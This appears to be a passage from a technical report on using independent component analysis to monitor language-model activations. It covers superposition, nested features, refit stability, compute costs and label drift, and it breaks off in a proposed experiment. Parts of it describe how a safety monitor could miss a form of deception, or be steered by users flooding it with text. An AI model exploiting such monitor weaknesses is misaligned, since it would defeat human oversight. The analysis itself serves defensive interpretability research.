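Applying the mixing model x = As to a language model's activations assumes that there are no more sources than dimensions, that the sources are independent, and that each source has one direction, which stays the same across texts. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly, and some violations do more harm than others. Some only blur a component, so that it mostly follows one feature but picks up a little of several others. More harmful violations produce a misleading component, which can look clean and have a sensible label, yet match no feature of the model or stay inactive in cases that the label covers.

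### More sources than dimensions

The smallest example of superposition has three features in two dimensions. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The activation is x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₃a₃. A square W has two rows, so it gives two outputs for three sources, and neither output can isolate a source. For example, an output w·x excludes s₂ and s₃ only if w is at right angles to both a₂ and a₃, and the only such vector in the plane is zero. If the sources are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear output for s₁ projects x onto a₁, which gives s₁ − ½s₂ − ½s₃. A third of this output's variance is interference from s₂ and s₃.

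No method can determine the three strengths from x alone, because the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves x unchanged. A method needs extra information, for example that strengths are never negative and that few are non-zero at once. The table shows what happens when every active feature has strength 1.

| Active features | x | Readings along a₁, a₂, a₃ | Readings with negatives set to zero |
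|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Setting negative readings to zero, as an SAE's encoder does, gives the right answer when only one feature is active. If each of three features is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.03% of tokens. ICA doesn't set negative readings to zero, because its outputs are linear in x.

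The same limit applies to any number of sources. Take m uncorrelated sources in d dimensions and ask what share of each source's variance the best linear output can recover. These shares are the diagonal entries of a projection onto d dimensions, so they add up to exactly d and average d/m. No learning rule for W can do better. For sources that are active on 1% of tokens, with equal positive and negative values, the result is:

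| Sources per dimension | Average share recovered | Size of an active source, in standard deviations of the interference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | No interference |
| 2 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 |

Moderate superposition therefore blurs the outputs, while at 100 sources per dimension a typical source disappears into the interference.

These figures are for outputs designed by someone who knows A, and ICA may not find those outputs. In the three-feature example, every projection has the same excess kurtosis, half that of a source. A method based on kurtosis therefore cannot distinguish between angles, and it returns two arbitrary mixtures. If the sources have an excess kurtosis of 97, each mixture has 48.5, which looks like a strongly non-Gaussian component. The example is unusually symmetric, and less regular arrangements would favour some directions. Even then,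 ICA keeps its outputs uncorrelated, which here means at right angles, so at most one could line up with a feature.

The evidence that language models have many more features than dimensions comes mostly from SAEs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million of the features were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Anthropic has not published the model's width, but even with 10,000 dimensions, the largest SAE would have over 1,000 such features per dimension.

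These numbers depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researchers choose, so they don't measure how many features the model has. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that a larger SAE may replace one feature with several more specific ones. The number of live features would then keep growing with the dictionary even if the model had few features.

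ICA theory extends to cases with more sources than dimensions. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) characterises when the data determine the mixing matrix. If no source is Gaussian, they determine it whenever no two columns lie along the same line. If one source is Gaussian, almost any matrix is identifiable with at most d(d − 1)/2 sources, where d is the number of dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, this limit is 294,528. Beyond the limit, or for special matrices, identification can fail. For example, when the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and the third source is Gaussian, Wang and Seigal construct another set of independent sources that gives exactly the same distribution of observations with (1, 2) as the third column. The method in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) has a similar limit of d(d + 1)/2 sources.

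Wang and Seigal note that even when the mixing matrix is known, the sources cannot be recovered if they outnumber the observations, as in the three-feature example. A monitor that reports which features are active on each token would therefore need a further step that assumes sparsity. Wang and Seigal's algorithm also starts from all the fourth-order averages of the data, and there are about 15 billion distinct averages in 768 dimensions. None of the local rules described earlier does anything comparable.

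ICA would work best if a model had at most d strong features and a great many weak ones that add up to nearly Gaussian noise. Forré proves that the strong sources remain identifiable despite Gaussian noise of any covariance, if their directions are linearly independent and no source contains an independent Gaussian part. Ordinary whitening would treat the noise as signal and tilt the directions somewhat, and the noise would remain in the outputs. The components would be blurred but would roughly follow real features.

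### Dependent features

Two on/off features that are active on fractions p₁ and p₂ of tokens are independent only if both are active on a fraction p₁p₂. *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (Daubechies et al., 2009) applies the same condition to active regions in brain scans and notes that sparse regions which barely overlap are nearly independent. If two features are each active on 1% of tokens, independence requires them to overlap on 0.01% of tokens, or one in 10,000. If they never overlap, their correlation is still only about −0.01. Sparse features that exclude each other should therefore cause ICA little trouble.

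ICA mixes features together more when they share a topic. Suppose legal text makes up 5% of a corpus, and 20 features are active only there, each on a random 20% of the legal tokens. Each feature is then active on 1% of all tokens, but any two coincide 20 times as often as they would by chance, and their correlation is 0.19. ICA's outputs are uncorrelated, so they cannot match these features exactly. The mixing is mild, though, since the average correlation between an output and its feature can be as high as 0.96.

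Nested concepts are more dangerous. Let P be 1 if a word starts with L and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the word is "lion". For easy numbers, suppose that P is active on 5% of tokens and C on 0.1%. Since C is never active without P, their correlation is 0.14, and again they can't both be outputs. C is rarer and much more non-Gaussian, so its direction is a maximum of kurtosis, and ICA can recover it exactly. The other output must be uncorrelated with C, which makes it

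P − 0.95C

This output is 1 for "lamp" and 0.05 for "lion". Anyone who looked at its strongest examples would label it "words starting with L" and have no reason to suspect that it misses "lion". If P stood for deception and C for one common form of it, a monitor that relied on the component for P would miss that form. Determinant maximisation, which tolerates correlated sources, doesn't resolve this case either, because P and P − C both stay between 0 and 1 and give the same determinant.

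SAEs have a version of this problem called feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which a feature for words starting with L could stay inactive on "lion" because a feature for "lion" itself was active. They also mention a "meta SAE" that broke SAE features down into more specific ones. Both results suggest that concepts in language models are often nested. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, but the available measure was not designed for the type of layer they used.

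Counting how often each pair of SAE features is active together would measure dependence more directly, but it would probably understate it. SAE training penalises activity, so it favours dictionaries in which one specific feature replaces two overlapping ones. Low dependence between learned features could therefore come from the training method instead of the language model.

### Features with several dimensions

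Some concepts may need more than one direction to represent. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as one of seven equally spaced points on a circle, and that this feature is active on 1% of tokens. Within the plane of the circle, the variance and the excess kurtosis (1.5/0.01 − 3 = 147) are the same in every direction. ICA would return two very non-Gaussian components for this plane, each responding most strongly to one or two days. But their angle within the plane would be arbitrary, so another fit could give components that peak on different days. A user who treated the two components as separate concepts would be misled, although analysing them together would recover the feature.

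Paulo and Belrose cite work suggesting that some features in language models don't reduce to single directions. They propose that SAEs with different starting weights might break up such a feature in different ways.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They placed 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 in a single plane. They then added up eight features at a time and trained SAEs on the sums, with different random starting weights. The 80 unrelated features reappeared in nearly every SAE, but each feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another SAE.

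The researchers ran this test to explain an earlier finding from 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Features that rarely reappeared across SAEs spanned a smaller space, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the full 768, compared with 80–81% for features that nearly always reappeared. The unstable features differed from one SAE to the next but occupied a similar space, which fits the idea that SAEs divide up shared regions in different ways. But this space still had more than 450 effective dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. It may also have measured smaller partly because there were only about a fifth as many unstable features, and fewer directions tend to fill a space less evenly. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that this mechanism explains every unstable feature.

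### A mixture that stays fixed

SAEs provide some evidence that feature directions are roughly constant. Their decoders use the same directions for every text, and the main SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues still explained about 89% of the variance on held-out tokens. But this is an average over general web text, so a feature could change direction in legal documents or computer code without affecting it much. Fitting ICA separately to several kinds of text and comparing the directions would be a better test.

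The mixture is not the same at every layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE on activations from all the layers of a model. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. For an individual feature, the variance in the layer where it was active was about 100 times as large across many tokens as for a single token. Fitting each layer separately, as Liu and Han did, avoids this difficulty but requires matching the components between layers.

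The statistics of the sources can change between documents even if their directions stay fixed. The feature in the earlier example is active on 1% of tokens and has an excess kurtosis of 97. If it is active on 20% of the tokens in a long legal document, its excess kurtosis within that document falls to 2. If it is active on more than a third of them, its excess kurtosis becomes negative, and a rule for finding super-Gaussian sources will move away from it. This doesn't matter for a batch fit to varied text, but an online rule that processes one document at a time could lose components it had already learned.

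### Components from data without independent sources

ICA always returns components, whether or not independent sources produced the data, because some rotation of any white data makes the outputs most non-Gaussian. So neither finding components nor finding high kurtosis is evidence of independent sources.

One partial check is to measure the dependence that remains between the outputs. If two unit-variance outputs are independent, the average of y₁²y₂² is 1. The table shows this check for the examples above, with components found using kurtosis. In the shared-topic row, the features have random signs, so they are uncorrelated.

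| Data | Excess kurtosis of the outputs | Average of y₁²y₂² | Do refits agree? | Do the outputs match features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent features, each active on 1% of tokens | 97 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Two such features that share a topic | 97 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Three such features in two dimensions | 48.5 | 17 | No | No |
| One circular feature, active on 1% of tokens | 147 | 50 | No | Only as a pair |
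| "Starts with L" and "lion" | 15 and 995 | 0.001 | Yes | Only "lion" |

The check detects dependence in every case but the first. It doesn't show whether the dependence is harmful, since features that share a topic fail it even though ICA recovers them correctly. Refitting from different starting weights is more useful because it exposes the arbitrary mixtures in the third and fourth rows. It would not reveal the problem with "starts with L", because every fit would leave out "lion" in the same way. Finding that kind of error requires testing the component on examples that its label should cover, chosen without looking at the component's activity.

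### The dispute over brain scans

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar question since 1998, when researchers first applied ICA to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scan records changes in blood flow in many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. In the usual analysis, each source is a map of the brain and each voxel is a sample. *Modelling with independent components* (Beckmann, 2012) recounts that Karl Friston soon objected that different brain functions may share much of the same cortex. Beckmann adds that maps can overlap and still be independent, as long as knowing one gives no information about another.

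Daubechies and colleagues argued that ICA works on such scans because the maps are sparse, not because they are independent. In one simulation, they drew a rectangular active region in each of two maps of 100 by 100 points, mixed the maps, and applied FastICA and Infomax, the method of Bell and Sejnowski. When the regions covered 15% and 20% of the maps, both algorithms failed in a case where the maps were exactly independent, but succeeded when the regions did not overlap, which made the maps dependent. With regions of 4% and 5%, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap. However, FastICA showed some preference for independence when the regions were larger.

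The researchers also scanned three volunteers who watched two flashing wedges on a screen. They varied the overlap between the wedges so that the resulting brain maps would be independent in one condition and dependent in the others. Independence made little difference to how well ICA recovered the maps. ICA usually did better when the analysis included more of the brain, which made the active regions a smaller share of the voxels.

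Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the algorithms failed in the simulations because the larger regions gave the sources two-peaked distributions with an excess kurtosis close to zero (0.001 to 0.26). FastICA with a kurtosis contrast can hardly detect such sources, and Infomax in its usual form assumes a single sharp peak. A more flexible ICA algorithm separated the sources at every region size. They also tried regions that filled nearly the whole map. These sources were the least sparse by the original definition, but their excess kurtosis was 5.6, and FastICA and Infomax both separated them well.

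Daubechies and colleagues also presented an example in which ICA successfully separated what they called Gaussian components, which would be impossible. Calhoun and colleagues showed that each source was really a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis above 3.

The reply explains the simulations convincingly, but its test with nearly full regions is less decisive than it looks. When almost every point is active, the few inactive points are the ones far from the average. Once the mean is subtracted, as ICA does, the map is sparse in much the same sense as one with a few active points. Calhoun and colleagues themselves discuss how sparsity depends on the choice of zero. They also do not reanalyze the wedge scans. Later imaging research has not settled on one approach. *A novel subject-wise dictionary learning approach* describes ICA as the most successful data-driven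 method for such scans but repeats the doubt about independence, while *Identifying the role of (dis)inhibition in the vicious cycle of substance use* used a sparsity-based method instead, partly for its stability.

Both sides' results imply that FastICA and similar algorithms can find the right directions for sparse features in language models, even when the features are somewhat dependent, because these algorithms search for non-Gaussian outputs. Finding readable components therefore doesn't show that a model's features are independent. Standard algorithms can also miss features whose distributions are nearly Gaussian or have several peaks, even when every assumption of the independent-source model holds.

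### Agreement between refits

If two fits to the same data disagree, at least one has not found a unique set of sources. In the repeated ICA fits to word embeddings described earlier, fewer than half of the component clusters were reproducible. For activations, researchers have mostly used SAEs to study whether repeated fits agree.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so even shared features need not be very alike. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. In Llama 3 8B,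 two SAEs with 131,000 features apiece, trained from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features.

Many features that appeared in only one SAE were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. An interpretable feature therefore won't necessarily appear in another fit.

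The type of SAE strongly affects how much its features depend on the random seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute such earlier findings to smaller dictionaries and to the older design that penalises total activity. Newer TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features for each token, depend more on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. With the older design, 81% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, compared with 52% for their main TopK SAEs. But the older design explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%).

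The unstable features seem to matter less than the stable ones. In the main TopK SAEs, about 10% of features were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs. Removing a random set of these harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

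Refitting can also help distinguish trained models from random ones when interpretability scores do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automated descriptions of the features could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found for other models, but almost no features were stable across refits. The ICA fit to a randomly weighted model suggested earlier could include the same check.

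### What a model's predictions can determine

Another difficulty is that the activations depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. At the last layer, a language model gives token k a probability proportional to exp(uₖ·x), where x is the final activation and uₖ is a learned vector for that token. For any invertible matrix B, replacing every x with Bx and every uₖ with (Bᵀ)⁻¹uₖ leaves the predictions unchanged.

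Under mild conditions, this is the only freedom. Suppose two models of the same width d make identical predictions on every text. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of tokens k and 0 is (uₖ − u₀)·x in one model and (u′ₖ − u′₀)·x′ in the other. Choose d tokens and stack the differences as the rows of matrices L and L′. Then

Lx = L′x′

and if both matrices are invertible, x′ = (L′)⁻¹Lx. The final activations of the two models therefore differ only by a linear map.

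ICA could in principle remove the remaining ambiguity. If x = As, then Bx = (BA)s, which is another mixture of the same sources. ICA would therefore find the same components in two models whose activations differ by B, up to order, sign and scale. An SAE has no such guarantee, because B changes the lengths and angles on which its reconstruction error depends. ICA has this advantage only if the activations fit the model x = As, and dividing each activation by its length would break that fit. The argument also covers only the last layer, because two models can make the same predictions while computing them quite differently in earlier layers.

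Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, propose a measurement that does not depend on coordinates. They treat a model's layers as steps in time, describe each activation by a fixed set of functions, and fit a matrix T that predicts the values of these functions at the next layer. A change of coordinates turns T into BTB⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen prove that the eigenvalues can be estimated from n samples with an error proportional to 1/√n, provided the set of functions is rich enough to describe how its values change from layer to layer. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the error shrank as n^−0.506, close to the predicted n^−0.5.

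Dhor and Chen conclude that these eigenvalues are a fingerprint of the model, not a readable decomposition. The corresponding directions were worse than principal components at predicting which edits would disrupt a simple grammatical task. The fingerprint might help detect that someone has changed a model, but it would not show which features are active on a token. It may also be too sensitive to identify what similar models have in common, since two copies of one architecture trained from different seeds counted as distinct by Dhor and Chen's criterion.

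## The cost and stability of running a local rule on a deployed model

Nobody appears to have published a test of a local online ICA rule on a trained network's activations. Five searches of arXiv, where most such work appears, had found none as of early December 2026, though they would have missed an experiment described only in a blog post or forum. Barez and colleagues mention no local rule in the passage on ICA in their November 2026 survey. In the closest work, Liu and Han used batch FastICA. The cost of a local rule therefore has to be calculated, and its likely failures have to be inferred from related methods.

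### Memory and arithmetic

Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of d = 2,304 dimensions, so a full unmixing matrix W has d² = 5.3 million weights and takes up 21 MB at 32 bits per weight. The network of Bahroun and colleagues also learns a lateral matrix M of the same size, which brings the total to 42 MB. Covering all 26 of the model's layers would take 0.55 GB for W alone and 1.1 GB with M. The model's own weights take up at least 4 GB at 16 bits per weight.

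The weights of W need 32 bits even if the model uses 16. For a component with an excess kurtosis of 20, the theory for a single cubic Hebbian neuron limits the step size to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. At half that step size, a typical update changes a weight by roughly 0.001%. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2%, so a network with its weights stored in that format would hardly learn.

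The table counts operations per token for one layer, where an operation is one multiplication and one addition.

| Method | Operations | In millions | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen W, no learning | d² | 5.3 | 21 MB |
| Error-gated rule | 2d² | 10.6 | 21 MB |
| Amari's non-local rule | 3d² | 15.9 | 21 MB |
| Similarity matching, 23 settling steps | 26d² | 138 | 42 MB |

The model needs at least 2 billion operations per token, about one for each parameter. The error-gated rule would add at most 0.5% to this per layer, or 14% for all 26 layers. Similarity matching needs more operations because its outputs must settle before each update. If the largest eigenvalue of M is ten times the smallest, the outputs need about 23 steps to come within 1% of their final values, even with the best step size. Similarity matching on all 26 layers would then take up to 1.8 times as many operations as running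 the model. A program could instead factorise M once per batch and solve for the outputs directly, which takes d² operations per token, but the computation would no longer be local.

Moving data may be a bigger problem than arithmetic. To change W after every token, a processor has to read 21 MB and write 21 MB back. At 10,000 tokens a second, that is 420 GB a second for a single layer. Adding up the updates from 1,000 tokens and applying them together reduces this traffic a thousandfold and should barely affect learning, because the steps are so small.

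On a live server, an ICA rule can use less memory than training a user's adapter, a small set of extra weights. *Online Learning for LLMs* (2026) considers servers that also train adapters. Such a server can keep the intermediate activations from processing the prompt to avoid recomputing them during training, but this uses memory. An ICA rule doesn't send errors back through the model, so the server can discard each activation right after using it to update W.

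### When online learning saves something

One million activations from one layer of Gemma take up 9.2 GB at 32 bits. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports saving about 20 pebibytes of activations, more than two million times as much, to train over 400 SAEs. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data for the successor project, Gemma Scope 2.

Online ICA saves less storage than these figures suggest. SAE projects need so much storage because they train each dictionary on billions of tokens and cover many layers and several models. Batch ICA on a million activations already avoids nearly all of that storage.

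Batch ICA is also quick. Each FastICA iteration takes about 2d² operations per activation. If a layer of Gemma needed 228 iterations, the average for GPT-2 Small with the best settings, the fit would take 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 10 trillion operations a second would finish in about four minutes. Running the model on a million tokens to obtain the activations would take almost as long, but one run would produce them for all 26 layers.

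An online rule probably wouldn't need less arithmetic than FastICA. By the estimate in the section on measurements, a single Hebbian neuron needs about 306 million Gemma activations to find a component with an excess kurtosis of 20. If the error-gated rule needed the same number, it would use 300 times as many activations as FastICA and perform somewhat more operations (3.2 × 10¹⁵).

A deployed model computes activations anyway, but storing 306 million samples would take 2.8 TB per layer, or 73 TB for the whole model. Online learning avoids that storage, which matters if a method needs that many samples. If a million are enough, as Liu and Han's results suggest for many components, saving storage is not a good reason to learn online.

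A program can often keep running averages and discard the activations, even when the sample is huge. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) computed whitening statistics from 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The activations would take up 4.6 TB, but their covariance matrix takes up only 21 MB. Fourth-order blind identification needs just one more matrix of that size, which a program could accumulate from later traffic before computing its eigenvectors. This would require no stored samples and no local rule, but it still could not separate sources with equal kurtosis.

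Not storing activations also partly protects users' privacy. However, each update adds a multiple of the current activation to every row of W, so a rare and very large activation could leave a recognisable trace. Labelling components also raises a privacy problem, because people do it by reading the texts that activate each component most strongly. A provider that doesn't want to keep users' texts could instead apply a frozen copy of W to the model's activations on public documents. That would work for common features but might give no examples of a component that appears only in private traffic, and such components may be the most important ones to explain when monitoring the model.

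The other possible benefit, tracking change, is probably limited. The weights of a deployed model usually stay fixed between releases, so the directions in its mixing matrix shouldn't drift from day to day. The mix of texts does change, which alters how often each feature is active. When the provider replaces the model, it can run a new batch fit before release. Liu and Han similarly suggest that ICA takes little enough computation to refit for different datasets.

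### What locality adds

Amari's non-local rule also runs online, so it saves the same storage and can track change equally well. Locality matters only if information is hard to move within the network, which it isn't on a GPU. Replacing Amari's rule with the error-gated rule would save d² operations per token, or less than 0.3% of the model's own arithmetic per layer. That saving doesn't seem worth the noisier learning signal.

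Even the matrix inverse in Bell and Sejnowski's rule would be practical to compute. Inverting W takes roughly d³, or 12 billion, operations, but a program could do this once every 4,096 tokens, which averages 3 million operations per token.

Neuromorphic chips suit local rules better. They place memory and arithmetic together, as a brain does, so each connection can have its own small circuit. Isomura and Toyoizumi state that the error-gated rule takes on the order of N² steps per update on a serial computer but only on the order of N on such parallel hardware, where N is the number of outputs. With N = 2,304, the global signal would add only 4,608 fixed connections to the 5.3 million adjustable ones.

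Three features of such hardware could still cause problems. The first is low precision. A connection with only 256 possible strengths can't store changes of 0.001% unless the hardware rounds at random. The second is leakage between neighbouring circuits. *Hebbian Crosstalk Prevents Nonlinear Unsupervised Learning* (2008) simulated this by moving part of each Hebbian update in Bell and Sejnowski's rule to another connection on the same neuron. With leakage, the separating weights are generally no longer an equilibrium, because the term (Wᵀ)⁻¹ balances the correct Hebbian update, not the altered one. The third is timing. *Asynchronous Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks* (2025) points out that classical networks with lateral inhibition learn only after their outputs have settled, but real inputs may change before then.

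Language models currently run mostly on GPUs and similar processors, so a neuromorphic monitor would have to receive 9.2 KB per token per layer from another device. At best, it would reduce the monitor's own resource use, which is already small. The case for a local rule would be much stronger if the language model itself ran on neuromorphic hardware.

### Dictionaries that need little training

The best alternative for saving computation may be *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025), which does not use ICA. It builds a dictionary directly from activations. For each new activation, the method finds the dictionary entry that best matches it, subtracts that entry's contribution and repeats this a fixed number of times. If the remaining error is above a threshold, the activation itself becomes a new entry.

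On GPT-2 Small, ITDA averaged eight minutes per dictionary, while an SAE took two to eight hours. ITDA reached its best performance with 1.2 million tokens, whereas the SAEs used hundreds of millions. The researchers also built dictionaries from a million activations for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on a consumer GPU. On Pythia models, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than older SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs, and on Gemma 2 2B it did much worse than SAEs. It did consistently worse than ICA in Liu and Han's sparse probing tests.

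ITDA can have more entries than dimensions, so superposition doesn't limit it in the way it limits a square W. Its entries also don't change once added, so further learning can't make their labels false. But to read an activation, ITDA compares it with the whole dictionary. With 16,384 entries, this takes 38 million operations, about seven times as many as computing Wx, and a simple implementation repeats the comparison for every entry it selects.

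Each ITDA entry is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. These labels are convenient but can mislead. For example, one entry in the dictionary for the 70-billion-parameter Llama came from the token "a" but responded to offers of help, particularly with homework. If the dictionary grew on live traffic, the labels would include users' prompts, so ITDA would lose the main privacy advantage of online learning.

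### Outliers and slow components

Very large activations are the most immediate threat to an online rule. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models (78% in Gemma 2 2B). They attribute this to unusually large values at a few positions and in a few dimensions.

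Suppose that in Gemma, one token in 1,000 carries all the variance along this direction. The squared distance of its activation from the mean would be about 3,500 times that of an ordinary token. In the similarity-matching network with fixed weights, the decay term |y|²cᵢxⱼ/λᵢ² grows with the fourth power of that distance. If W and M start as the identity matrix, this token would make the term about 12 million times as large as usual, which could erase everything the network had learned. The error-gated rule with a Laplace prior is less sensitive, because total surprise grows in proportion to the outputs instead of their squares.

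Whitening alone doesn't stop a few tokens from dominating the learning. A direction with unit variance that is active on one token in 1,000 has a value of about 32 when active, and a cubic rule turns this into about 32,000. Dividing each activation by its length, as Liu and Han did, is a better safeguard. Excluding the first token may also help in some models. In Delisle and Tan's measurements, this reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A simple alarm could track how much of each component's total weight change comes from the largest 0.1% of updates. If that share is high, a few tokens are driving the learning.

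McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that the size of raw activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so they divide all the activations at a given site by a single number to make the same training settings work everywhere. An online rule needs this scaling even more. If activations are ten times as large, a fourth-power term is 10,000 times as large, so a step size that works at one layer could make learning diverge at another.

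Slow components are harder to notice. By the same estimate for one Hebbian neuron, two components that Liu and Han's annotators labelled in Gemma would need very different numbers of samples:

| Component | Excess kurtosis | Estimated samples | Time at 10,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "have" | 163 | 4.6 million | 8 minutes |
| Immigration policy | 6.3 | 3.1 billion | 3.6 days |

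These times assume a separate, well-chosen step size for each component. With a shared step size, fluctuations caused by one component could delay another for much longer. Meanwhile, the monitor would list hundreds of clear components for individual words, and users might wrongly conclude that learning had finished.

The usual test for convergence, that the weights have almost stopped changing, could reinforce this impression, because a neuron moves very little both in the search phase and after it has found its source. Measuring the kurtosis of its output on new text can often distinguish the two cases, since the output is usually close to Gaussian during the search phase. A component that really has low kurtosis would still be ambiguous, and the best check then is whether another run from different starting weights also finds it.

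### When labels become false

The most dangerous failure for a monitor is a component that changes meaning while keeping its label. The order and sign of components are arbitrary in a batch fit, but they stay fixed once the fit is complete. In an online network, two outputs could gradually exchange sources, or one could move from a feature for medical fraud to one for medical billing. The output's variance and kurtosis might not reveal the change.

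In the similarity-matching network, when two sources have equal kurtosis, nothing pulls their outputs back after a random disturbance, so the outputs can drift. Suppose each token rotates the pair of outputs by a random angle of about a millionth of a radian. At 10,000 tokens a second, the typical rotation is 1.7 degrees after a day and 32 degrees after a year. At 32 degrees, 28% of each output's variance comes from the other source. An alarm that compares today's weights with yesterday's would miss this drift because the daily change is so small. Detecting it requires comparing today's weights with the weights at the time the outputs were labelled.

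A change in the traffic can cause faster drift. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) warns that the outputs of learning systems are typically unreliable while they adapt to a change in the data, and that choosing a method to detect such changes is a key challenge. This is a serious drawback for safety monitoring because a monitor should be reliable on unusual traffic. Users could also influence the monitor deliberately, for example by sending enough text to make a rare feature common, and the rule might then stop representing that feature.

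The obvious remedy is to separate monitoring from learning. The provider would apply a frozen matrix W, whose components have tested labels, to the live activations while a second copy, W′, continued to learn. Periodically, the provider would match the components of W′ to those of W and decide whether to replace W with W′.

Matching by the angle between weight vectors can fail badly. Suppose the activations have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation. The vectors w = (0.1, 1) and w′ = (−0.1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they look nearly identical. But the covariance of their outputs is 0.1 × (−0.1) × 100 + 1 × 1 = 0. The two components are completely uncorrelated. A better measure is the correlation between outputs on a fixed set of public texts:

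ρᵢⱼ = wᵢᵀCw′ⱼ / √[(wᵢᵀCwᵢ)(w′ⱼᵀCw′ⱼ)]

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations on those texts. The provider would then pair the components one to one so that the sum of the absolute correlations is as large as possible, and flip the sign of W′ wherever a correlation is negative.

Delisle and Tan, like Paulo and Belrose, use a threshold of 0.7 to match SAE features. Even if applied to correlations, that threshold would be too lenient for keeping a label, because two outputs with a correlation of 0.7 share only half their variance. At 0.95, they share 90%. A rare but important failure could still fall within the remaining 10%, so each label should also have its own test sentences, like those Liu and Han's annotators wrote. The provider would rerun all these tests before adopting W′.

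The same procedure could carry labels over to a new version of the model. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 3's chat models by starting from those for the base models, so that they could compare the two sets directly. An ICA network could start from the old W, which should also avoid most of the search for components. But a similar direction in the new model might have a different meaning, so the test sentences would still be needed.

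### A proposed experiment

A direct test would take fairly little compute, and it could start with GPT-2 Small, which should need far fewer samples than Gemma. The thresholds in the proposal below are matters of judgement.

In the first stage, the experimenter would generate 2,304 artificial sources, each active on between 0.5% and 10% of samples, and mix them with a random matrix. Further runs would include groups of sources that occur together, occasional outliers, and twice as many sources as dimensions. The experimenter would then add 100 artificial sources, each active on 1% of tokens, to real activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Since these sources are known, ordinary regression gives the best linear output for each. If the artificial source supplies half of that output's variance and the rest is roughly Gaussian, the output has an excess kurtosis of about 24, close to the typical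 values Liu and Han found for real components.

The second stage would compare the error-gated rule, similarity matching, Amari's rule and FastICA on the same stream of up to a billion unmodified activations from public text. FastICA would use only the first 1 million and the first 10 million activations, in separate runs. All methods would have the same normalisation, whitening and number of trial settings. The experimenter would choose the settings by kurtosis on separate text, without looking at the planted sources. Each online rule would also run once starting from the FastICA solution, to separate difficulty in finding components from difficulty in keeping them.

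Two controls would show what the methods find when there is little to find: Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations, and a copy of Gemma with random weights. The second would also show how many components come from the text alone.

A local rule would succeed if it met all of these conditions:

1. It recovers at least 80% of the sources planted in real activations, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between its output and the best linear one.
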